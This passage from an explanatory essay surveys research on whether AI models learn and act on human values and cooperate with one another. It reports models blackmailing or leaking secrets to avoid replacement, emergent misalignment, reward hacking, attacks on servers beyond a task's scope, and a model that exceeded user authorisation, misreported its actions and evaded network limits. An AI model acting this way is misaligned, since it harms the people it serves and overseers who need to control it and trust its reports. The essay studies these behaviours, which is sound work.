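The ratings accurately reflected which answers people liked, so more ratings of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Confirmation bias probably adds to the problem, because a user who gives more weight to views he already holds will reward a model that agrees with him and become more certain he is right.

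The testers' remarks were also data, but they affected the outcome only after people at OpenAI decided to give them more weight. The account is the company's own explanation of a single episode, so we can't use it to estimate how often approval and benefit diverge. It does show that they can diverge badly enough for a developer to withdraw a model that people had rated highly.

### Staying uncertain and asking

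Assistance games are meant to improve an assistant's relationship with its user by changing the assistant's goal. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes them as games in which the person and the assistant share a reward function that the assistant is initially uncertain about. The reward depends on what the person really wants, not on her feedback, so the assistant gains nothing by tricking her into a thumbs-up and has a reason to learn more about what she wants.

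Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the woman still typing at two in the morning wants another reply and a 30% chance that she would rather stop. A welcome reply is worth 1 point, an unwelcome one is worth −2, and ending the conversation is worth 0. Replying is therefore worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 points on average. If the assistant asks first and she answers truthfully, it can reply only when she wants it to, which is worth 0.7 on average. It should therefore ask unless the interruption takes away more than 0.6 points. If the assistant were 99% sure that she wanted a reply, it should ask only if the interruption took away less than 0.02 points.

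*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to a robot in a kitchen. A person says she wants a quick Italian dinner, puts water on to boil and later adds pasta. Her request, like an incomplete contract, leaves most of the meal open, but her actions narrow it down. The robot asks whether she wants red or white sauce only when it expects the answer to be worth the interruption. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes a system that lists possible goals in ordinary language, assigns each a probability and revises them during a conversation. It also draws on psychological research suggesting that people partly form their preferences while being asked about them. A badly worded question could therefore create the preference that the assistant then satisfies.

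*AssistanceZero* applies the approach to a larger problem, in which an assistant helps someone construct a building in the video game Minecraft without being told what it should look like. In a trial with human players, the assistant reduced the number of actions they needed to finish. This is encouraging because researchers had mostly tried the method on small problems, but a player who wants a house in Minecraft has a much more definite goal than most people have in a conversation.

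The assistant still needs a model of how people behave, so the smoker's problem returns. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person building with blocks has one of two shapes in mind, and a robot revises its guess after each block. The robot learns little from where she puts a block unless it knows where she would have put it if she had wanted the other shape. An assistant that assumes people stop when they want to stop will take every message after midnight as evidence that the woman wants to continue. By two it may be 99% sure, and it will then hardly ever ask her. The assistant's uncertainty about her goals protects her only if it is also uncertain about how well she pursues them.

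### Describing more than preferences

Even if the assistant asks, she may say she wants one more reply and mean it. An assistance game that rewards whatever she prefers would then have the assistant continue. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that AI researchers rely too much on preferences. In their view, people form preferences from their values and reasons, and a ranking of options leaves both out. Some values may not fit on one scale. A woman who has to choose between her sister's wedding and a job interview may not have assigned a number to either, and her choice wouldn't show that she had.

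They propose that developers align an assistant with standards suited to its role, and that the people it affects should have a say in those standards. We already expect a pharmacist to follow such standards, refusing some requests without trying to run the customer's life. A similar standard might require the late-night assistant to stop adding questions designed to keep the user typing, while leaving her free to continue.

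*Full-Stack Alignment* calls for "thick models of value", which would separate lasting values from passing preferences and represent the social setting in which people choose. It criticises written principles as well as preference rankings, because plain text doesn't show which of a person's statements express a value and which express a slogan or an impulse. With a richer model, an assistant could distinguish a woman who stays up chatting because she is enjoying herself from one who stays up because she is worried about tomorrow, even if they type the same words.

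A richer model has more unknowns, however, so choices alone support it even less well than a simple one. If a model with two unknown numbers can explain the smoker's choices in many ways, one that also includes his reasons, the norms he follows and his needs can explain them in many more. Building such a model therefore requires other kinds of evidence. People reveal their reasons mostly in conversation. Needs may be easier to learn than preferences in one respect, because evidence about them can come from how people's lives go, not only from what they choose. Medical research can establish that people who regularly sleep four hours a night do badly, whatever they say they want, though someone still has to judge what counts as doing badly.

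## Whether a model that knows human values acts on them steadily

An assistant may know from medical research that a woman typing at two in the morning needs sleep. We could check in several ways whether this knowledge helps her. We could ask the assistant what a considerate helper should do when a tired user says goodnight, which tests whether it can describe the value correctly. We could say goodnight to it ourselves in an ordinary chat and see whether it lets us go, which tests whether it acts on the value in familiar cases. Or we could have it run a late-night chat service for a month, with a target for minutes of conversation, and see whether it still lets people go in the fourth week. This would test whether it keeps acting on the value during a long task, even when doing so conflicts with its target.

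If caring were only a small step from understanding, as Sotala suggests, a model that could describe a value would usually act on it too. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can run, on a standard set of harmful requests. The model gave no harmful answers when the requests were worded plainly, but when the researchers disguised the same requests, it gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of them.

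Researchers stage dilemmas to test how models act under pressure. In one common test, a model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company secrets. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report that the open models Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B acted harmfully in 68% and 54% of trials, respectively, before any extra training.

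Ignorance of human values doesn't seem to be the cause. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what models often write when they choose blackmail in such a test. The model writes that its plan could count as blackmail, then goes ahead because a shutdown would end its work on its assigned goal.

### What models learn from text about AI

Much of the writing about AI is science fiction or warnings in which machines deceive their makers or refuse to be switched off. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn their behavior from such text. The researchers trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. The remaining two were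 trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chose badly in the documents for one version and well in those for the other.

The researchers then asked the models thousands of questions, each giving an AI assistant a choice between a good option and a harmful one. The invented documents covered the situations in only some of the questions, so the researchers could check whether the models had learned more than the answers to those questions.

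| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices, situations in the documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI that chose badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI that chose well | 9% | 6% |

Removing the bad examples helped, but adding good ones helped far more, even in situations the documents didn't describe. The good documents also explained why the AI rejected the harmful option, an explanation that training on almost no text about AI would lack.

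The advantage remained after ordinary assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. By then, the version trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary-text version. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad conduct may be easier to train away when a model's earlier training text contained a lot of it, so the effect of a given text is hard to predict.

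This is the best evidence in this part of the dispute for learning from data alone. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining brought most of the benefit, and the models lost at most 4 points on average in tests of ability. But these were small models choosing between two written options, which is closer to describing a value than to acting on it over a month of work.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that an assistant takes on traits from human characters in its training stories, and takes on more from characters who resemble it. In a related result, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in one staged dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They think their safety training, which consisted mostly of chats, did not cover dilemmas that required the model to act on its own, so the model fell back on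 what it had read about AI in general.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) argues on similar grounds that developers should train the assistant's character from the very start of pretraining, since values a model acquires early may last longer than ones added at the end. Tice and colleagues' result with documents added late in training gives some reason to doubt that starting so early matters that much.

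### How bad conduct spreads

A model that learns good conduct from a small amount of text can learn bad conduct the same way. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment, published in 2025, in which Betley and others trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then lied about facts, gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One interpretation is that the training turned the assistant into the sort of character who would write such code, more than it taught a habit of bad coding.

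Bad training affects a model's answers to some questions more than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity on a question before the bad training could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. The bad training therefore seems to build on tendencies the model already had.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to about 41%, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56% to 46%. The researchers then took the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to honesty in the original model and added it to the retrained one. The honesty score rose to between 75% and 79%,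 well above its original level. They conclude that the bad training had left the model's internal pattern for honesty intact. The rate of misaligned answers fell only to between 21% and 24%, so the fix was partial, but the experiment is fairly direct evidence that a model can keep a concept and stop acting on it.

This can happen without anyone writing bad examples. A team at Anthropic reported in 2025 that it can start with reward hacking on coding tasks, during the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use in practice. Training the model afterwards on human feedback left it misbehaving in some contexts. It helped more to tell the model during training that cheating on these tasks was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. A model that cheats with permission is still doing what its user wants, so cheating no longer implies a bad character and has less effect on the rest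 of its conduct. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used the method in training its production models.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this remedy and two others, and found that all three can hide the problem. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said he was bored on a fishing trip, but never when he said he was bored on a road trip.

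They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. But when the instructions made the questions look more like the code training, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% when only a fifth of the mixture was insecure code. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the bad code didn't remove the effect. With inoculation prompting, the sentence that permitted the bad behaviour could trigger it, and so could a sentence of similar form with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the model learned from its own answers or from examples that included reasoning, but it didn't disappear.

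A developer who tested these models only with ordinary questions would have found nothing wrong, because more good data had improved their conduct in familiar cases but left the bad conduct in place elsewhere. Good pretraining doesn't seem to prevent this. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI didn't protect a model against emergent misalignment.

### From a list of principles to explained reasons

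Developers also try to steady a model's conduct with written principles. In the first version of Constitutional AI, from 2022, models used a list of separate principles to criticise and revise their own answers. Nolan (2026) gives the example of a principle to choose the least racist or sexist response. Anthropic's 2023 list drew on sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

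In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with *Claude's Constitution*, a long document that explains its reasons. The document generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and it describes a model that understands its situation well enough to write the rules itself. When it announced the change, Anthropic acknowledged that specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable. Since 2024 OpenAI has used a different approach, deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a written specification before it answers.

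Kutasov and colleagues tested whether training a model on examples of good behavior works better when the examples include reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three kinds of staged dilemma. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant does the right thing in a very similar dilemma lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

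In a quite different set of conversations, the user has the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, for example on how to settle a copyright dispute about AI-generated content. Training on 3 million tokens (fragments of words) of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of staged dilemmas. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the constitution better. This step was essential, because without it the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

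The difference matters outside the laboratory. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. The training fixed the familiar cases but made the remaining faults harder to find, because the model now did well on the tests.

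Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about the constitution itself, along with stories about AI that behaves admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories related to blackmail. Some showed an AI setting boundaries with a user or coping with self-criticism. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

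Even so, these models hadn't fully adopted the values they could describe. They gave different answers about values depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap. *Self-CTRL* (2026) addresses a similar mismatch by rewarding a model when the principles it reports match its responses. This may not improve the model's conduct, since a model can also become consistent by describing its bad habits accurately.

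Li and colleagues trained models on example conversations that followed a specification, and some of the models first read documents that explained it. With the documents, harmful actions in the email test fell from 68% to 5% for one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% for the other. Without the documents, training on examples with written-out reasoning, a method based on part of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%.

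In a comparison of specifications, models given only rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify breaking it. One model did this 20% of the time. Splitting each rule into many detailed subrules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. This gives some support to Anthropic's preference for explaining reasons, although more detailed rules also helped.

With enough examples, the documents became less important. Li and colleagues increased the number of example conversations up to 80,000, and for one of the models, examples with reasoning did about as well without the documents, because both methods had brought misbehaviour close to zero. The documents mainly reduced the number of examples needed. Researchers at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme carried out both studies, which rely heavily on staged dilemmas, so other groups need to check the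 results with other tests.

### When structure arrives as data

Li and colleagues tested what such a document adds by training two copies of a model on different documents, then on the same conversations, in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie, among other choices. One copy's documents explained these preferences by a concern for what people can afford, and the other's by a fondness for American things. After training, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

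The documents determined which value the model learned, because the cheese conversations fit both values, much as the smoker's cigarettes fit several accounts of what he wants. More of these conversations wouldn't have favoured either value. The Decoder reports that the documents have to explain the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and that it isn't enough for the two to appear together.

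This makes the original dispute harder to state. Anthropic's constitution is explicit structure, but the model learns it as text, through the same kind of training it gets from a novel or a forum post. Supporters of learning from data can say that these results prove their point, since nobody had to build a special drive into the model or constrain it with penalties. Supporters of structure can answer that training on ordinary web text led to harmful choices 45% of the time in Tice and colleagues' test, and that the improvement came from millions of documents that researchers had commissioned for their content.

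I think both are right, and that the disagreement about the word "data" matters less than it seems. Models evidently learn values well from text, but somebody still has to choose the values. This leaves open whether a value learned from text will hold when something else in the model's training rewards the opposite.

### When later rewards pull the other way

Khursheed and colleagues set up such a conflict on purpose. They trained gpt-oss-20b on a short constitution whose rules included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They also included a rule about preferring certain cheeses, which the model was unlikely to follow without the training. It did follow the rule, which showed that the training had worked. The researchers then rewarded the model for answering disguised harmful requests and measured how often it gave seriously harmful answers to new ones.

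After 60 rounds of this, the original model gave harmful answers 82% of the time, and the versions with a constitution did so 60% of the time. After 120 rounds there was little difference between them. When the researchers kept rewarding the models throughout for following the constitution on other questions, the rate of harmful answers still reached 65%. Reminding the models of their constitution afterwards didn't bring back their refusals.

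The models with a constitution still recalled it, but it had changed how they justified harmful answers more than how they behaved. In 92% of their harmful answers, the written reasoning included a claim that the rule against harm didn't cover the request, for example because a weapon was only a small one. The original model reasoned like this in 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification at all.

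Giving reasons for the rules didn't help here. Khursheed and colleagues wrote three versions of the constitution: one with bare rules, one saying the rules apply because the constitution assigns them, and one deriving the other rules from America's interests. All three gave way about equally. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' result, because their models faced temptation in a test but had never been rewarded for giving in to it. America's interests are also a strange reason for avoiding harm, and a better reason might have held up longer.

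Some effects of the training did last. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for cheating on coding tasks, and the models learned to cheat. But on short written tasks unlike the coding ones, the versions with a constitution still cheated only about half as often as the original. The study used one small model and deliberately perverse rewards, both of which a real developer would try to avoid. But its main result agrees with Kutasov and colleagues, who don't expect their own methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where the training rewards cheating. It also fits Byrnes's view that the kindness a model learns by imitation is at risk once rewards favour something else.

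Further training can weaken a model's values even when the material is harmless. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained two of Li and colleagues' models further on unrelated, benign material. In this single run, both drifted back towards their original misbehaviour, though the one trained on documents about its specification drifted less. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed, and cites work by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. Developers now rely heavily on reasoning training, so whether the effects survive it may be the most important open question about the method.

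Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards opposing a model's stated values could be one factor behind real incidents in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task. A Claude model was also aware of the relevant limit, but it argued that its real targets were simulated and kept attacking them.

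### Order, wording and language

A model with steady values should also make the same decision when only morally irrelevant details change. Suppose a diner's AI assistant must decide whether to keep a spare table, and its instructions include the facts that the diner may bring a friend and that another party is waiting. The order of those facts should not affect its decision.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asked models which of two situations was morally worse. Earlier work had shown that models tend to favour an option because of its position, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders. Small changes to a prompt can also alter a model's judgement of a moral dilemma. Word choice and the order of scenarios shift people's moral judgements too, and researchers haven't settled whether the effect is larger in models.

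The language of the conversation can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude models into a simulated crisis in which they could launch a nuclear weapon. The prompt didn't mention ethics or civilians. In the most desperate version of the crisis, a Japanese word for moral duty appeared in 37% of one model's Japanese runs, while the word "moral" appeared in 3% of its English runs. The researchers chose the list of moral words after reading the answers, so the comparison is only exploratory, and moral language doesn't guarantee moral conduct. But the model presumably knew as much about morality in English as in Japanese, and it used that knowledge much more often in Japanese.

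An occasional reversal may do little harm when an assistant has one user, but a company that runs a million conversations a day can expect every ordering and wording of a question to turn up, including the ones that produce the worst answer. A user who wants a particular answer can also keep rephrasing the question until he gets it.

### Two weeks in a simulated town

Most of these tests take minutes. Emergence AI, a company that sells AI to businesses, wanted to see how agents behave over weeks. Its *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents in roles such as engineer or conflict mediator. The agents had to earn energy to survive, and could talk, vote on proposals, steal or commit arson. The company's basic rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of models.

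The town that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded no crimes, and all ten agents survived. Gemini 3 Flash's town recorded 683 crimes in 15 days. Grok 4.1 Fast's town recorded 183 in about four days and then collapsed. Agents can evidently keep to a list of prohibitions without looking after themselves or one another. Those running on GPT-5-mini committed only two crimes, but they did so little to stay alive that all of them died within a week.

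Claude agents committed some of the 352 crimes recorded in the mixed town, although the same model had committed none in a town of only Claude agents. Emergence AI suggests that they picked up bad norms from their neighbours. They may also have been defending themselves, or competing for energy that others were stealing. Under any of these explanations, their good conduct depended partly on the other agents in the town, which testing only a town of Claude agents would not have revealed.

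The figures don't deserve much weight. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) describes the project as five simulations. Emergence AI says that it ran each set-up several times with similar overall results, but it doesn't give the number of runs, and the published figures come from one run of each. It also doesn't explain what counted as a crime. It compared Sonnet with models that their makers sell as smaller or faster, so the differences may reflect general ability as well as values. The company itself says that it isn't making causal claims about the models.

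Peace in the Claude town may also have had a drawback. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour, which Emergence AI calls a rubber stamp. A town whose members never object can stay orderly for two weeks without having any way to catch a bad proposal.

### A model that went beyond its instructions

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its most capable model, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. It also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it sometimes used external tools when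 doing so was unsafe. Mint adds that a different model was involved in a separate incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around its network restrictions.

Staying within scope is one of the simplest values. Any current model can explain why an assistant allowed to book a table for four shouldn't also cancel the diner's other plans to make room for it. GPT-6.1 Astra had difficulty with this in long, complicated tasks, where it had many chances to decide that one more step would help. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing such tasks and less prone to stopping short, which OpenAI calls laziness. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its limits against letting it push through obstacles.

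A model that gives up easily will sometimes stay within its limits just because it stops early. Training it to be more persistent makes it run into those limits more often, which reveals a weak commitment to them that nobody had noticed. This may have happened here, though OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause. The press reports describe the failures but not how often they occurred, and one model's regression doesn't establish a trend. Still, this model was better than its predecessor at the work and worse at staying within its instructions, which counts against the expectation that more capable models will behave more steadily.

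## Whether learning agents cooperate when nothing enforces it

Suppose the two assistants in the restaurant game have no sense of guilt, no constitution and no contract, and learn only from the points they earn. Assistant A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q. Weighting each cell of the payoff table by its probability gives A's expected payoff:

2pq + 0 × p(1 − q) + 3(1 − p)q + 1 × (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 2q − p

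A learner of this kind moves p in whichever direction raises its payoff. The slope of the payoff in p is −1, whatever q is, so every update lowers p. If each update moves p by 0.05, an assistant that starts at 0.5 reaches 0 after ten updates and always defects from then on. B's payoff has the same form, so B ends up defecting too. More experience only improves A's estimate of the slope, which may be rough after a hundred evenings but will be very close to −1 after a million, so A becomes more certain that it should defect.

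The slope in q is +2, so A would gain twice as much from B's cooperation as it loses by cooperating itself. But in a one-off meeting, nothing A does affects q.

### Meeting again

The calculation changes if the same two assistants meet every Friday and remember the previous week, because A can then make its behaviour depend on B's. Let r be A's probability of cooperating after B cooperates minus its probability of cooperating after B defects. B still loses one point now by cooperating, but gains 2r points the next week from A's response. If we ignore the delay, the slope of B's payoff with respect to its own cooperation is 2r − 1, which is positive when r is above one half. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, r is 1, so B gains by cooperating.

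Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The endlessly repeated game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, and in one of them both players always defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, tested which equilibrium learning agents reach. Their payoffs were each 3 points lower than those of the restaurant game, so adding 3 converts their results to the restaurant scale. Each agent's strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Agents that treated the other player as a fixed part of the world averaged 1.02 points a round on the restaurant scale, which means they defected almost constantly. This is probably because agents with random starting strategies hardly reciprocate, so r begins near zero and both learn to defect before either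 has a reason to cooperate.

A method called LOLA lets agent A take account of how agent B learns. A normal learner chooses the change to its strategy that would bring the most reward against B's present strategy. A LOLA agent chooses the change that would bring the most reward after B's next update, including the effect of its own strategy on that update. This is called opponent shaping. In the one-off game, A cannot influence B's update, because B's slope is −1 whatever A does. In the repeated game, A can benefit by raising r, which makes B's next update more cooperative.

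Two LOLA agents averaged 1.94 points a round, close to the 2 they would get from constant cooperation, and learned tit-for-tat in 81% of cases, although neither was trained to value the other's payoff. When a LOLA agent met a normal learner, it got 1.72 points and the normal learner 1.46, so an agent has a selfish reason to adopt the method. The results were weaker in a harder game, in which two agents collect coins and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer the other agent's strategy from its behaviour instead of reading it directly, as agents from rival companies would have to.

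LOLA also assumes that the other agent is a normal learner, which is false when both use LOLA. According to *COLA* (2022), this makes the agents "arrogant", meaning that each expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. Shaping others also doesn't have to produce cooperation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents steered their partners towards mutual benefit in some games and exploited them in others.

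### Practice with many kinds of partner

LOLA is explicit structure, since its designers wrote a learning rule that accounts for how other agents learn. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got cooperation without such a rule. Their agents were small sequence models, networks that predict what comes next from everything so far, as language models do. The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, and each learned only to maximise its own reward. They played half their games against another learner and half against simple programs with randomly chosen strategies, and were not told which kind of partner they faced.

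The agents came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues traced this through several steps:

- To do well against so many different programs, an agent has to work out its partner's habits during the game and adapt to them.
- An agent that adapts is open to extortion. When the researchers froze one and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to reward it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share.
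- When two extortioners met, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthened the habit.

Agents that trained only against other learners ended up defecting. So did agents that were told at the start who their partner was. Cooperation depended on adaptability, which these agents didn't need because they didn't have to work out who their partner was. The second result is surprising, because recognising a partner usually helps cooperation.

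Considering only the learners, this result is the strongest evidence that selfish agents can learn to cooperate from experience alone. But the researchers imposed a mechanism by making the same two agents meet for 100 rounds. The result also comes from a single game with two players and two moves, and nobody has shown that it holds when thousands of assistants meet briefly and companies keep replacing them.

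### A choice between two groups

Language models are trained on much of what people have written about fairness and game theory, so they may behave differently from agents that learn from scratch. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested nine models and settings in a public goods game. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared project, which multiplied the tokens by 1.6 and divided them equally among the members of its group. When all seven were in one group, each contributed token returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the agent that gave it.

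Before contributing, each agent chose between two groups. In one, agents could not reward or punish each other. In the other, members saw what everyone had contributed and could spend up to 20 extra tokens on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from its target. Agents could therefore enforce cooperation only by joining the second group and spending tokens. Each agent finished the round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and with 40 if nobody contributed.

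The last five rows of the table are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Decisions to give 5 or fewer | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
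| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

People contributed 18.3 tokens on average in the 2006 experiment that the researchers adapted, so Llama did about as well as people did. But people punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite.

The models also explained their contributions differently. The conventional models cited encouraging cooperation in about 92% of their explanations, compared with 28% for o1-mini. In about another 28%, o1-mini openly described free-riding, or relying on the others' contributions. A separate language model classified the explanations, and a stated reason may not be the real cause of a decision, but the reasons were consistent with the models' behavior.

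The paper's title suggests that reasoning turns models into free-riders, which describes o1-mini well and o1-preview fairly well, but o3-mini badly. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini rarely free-rode and gave about half its tokens round after round. Its contributions rose with reasoning effort, though the high setting had only one run. In that run it earned just 37 tokens a round, less than if nobody had contributed, because its agents destroyed so much by punishing one another.

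### Does reasoning make models selfish?

The models in that comparison differ in much more than how long they reason. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) changed the reasoning and kept the model the same. In a one-off public goods game for four players, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once, but in 33 when it had to write out 15 steps first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer reduced cooperation by 58%. This evidence is weaker because GPT-4o wrote the list of steps itself, and in one example from the paper, the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The extra steps may have introduced a selfish goal as well as more thought.

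They also compared ready-made models with and without reasoning:

| Contributions in 100 trials | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking) | 99 | 93 |

Models in every family cooperated less with reasoning than without it, but the size of the drop varied enormously. DeepSeek's model cooperated little even without reasoning, while Claude still cooperated nearly always when it reasoned. How each company trained its models seems to matter at least as much as whether they reason.

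Li and Shirado put the OpenAI models into groups for ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it free-rode on GPT-4o's contributions, and GPT-4o then contributed less and less. Groups of only o1 averaged 740 points, while groups of only GPT-4o averaged 3,932. Users who each pick the assistant that does best for them could therefore all end up worse off, as in the restaurant game.

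All these models are now old, and work from 2026 gives a more complicated picture. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three later reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2) cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. They also cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation. This behavior is closer to tit-for-tat than to greed. But in CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, recent models consistently defected in one-off dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned first. Both results are consistent with newer models cooperating when they expect something in return.

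Some failures are harder to explain as a sensible response to incentives. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a task in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 still withheld information, and its private reasoning contained 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position", although the task involved no market or bargaining. GPT-4.1-mini almost never withheld information, but its groups did badly because it wasn't competent at the task. An agent therefore needs both the willingness and the skill to cooperate.

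### When a longer record makes things worse

*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that remembering more about a partner helps language-model agents decide whether to trust it only up to a point. Agents that saw the last two rounds could repair trust after a defection, but cooperation fell as the visible record grew longer. A defection and the defensive reply to it stayed in the prompt for many rounds, and the agents kept responding to them.

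In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested when in training this problem appears. They compared three versions of small open models from seven families: the pretrained model, the model after training on example answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds. Showing them the last forty rounds instead of the last two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the pretrained models, 8 points after training on example answers, and 11 points after the final stage. Most of the drop therefore came from training on example answers.

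The pretrained models also cooperated more overall. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma with forty rounds visible, they cooperated about 54% of the time, compared with about 10% for the fully trained models. This isn't evidence that they were kinder, because their rate stayed at 53 or 54% however much good a contribution did, which suggests that the payoffs hardly affected their choices. Later training may have made the models respond to the gains from defecting without teaching them how to sustain cooperation.

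These were models with at most 8 billion parameters, and other models behave differently. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared eleven models with people, whose contributions to a public good usually decline over repeated rounds. Seven of the models contributed more at the end of the game than at the start, three contributed the same amount, and only one contributed less. Most behaved like people in the first round, but none did in the last. A one-round test therefore gives little idea of how a group of agents will behave later.

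### A model's disposition or its reading of the prompt

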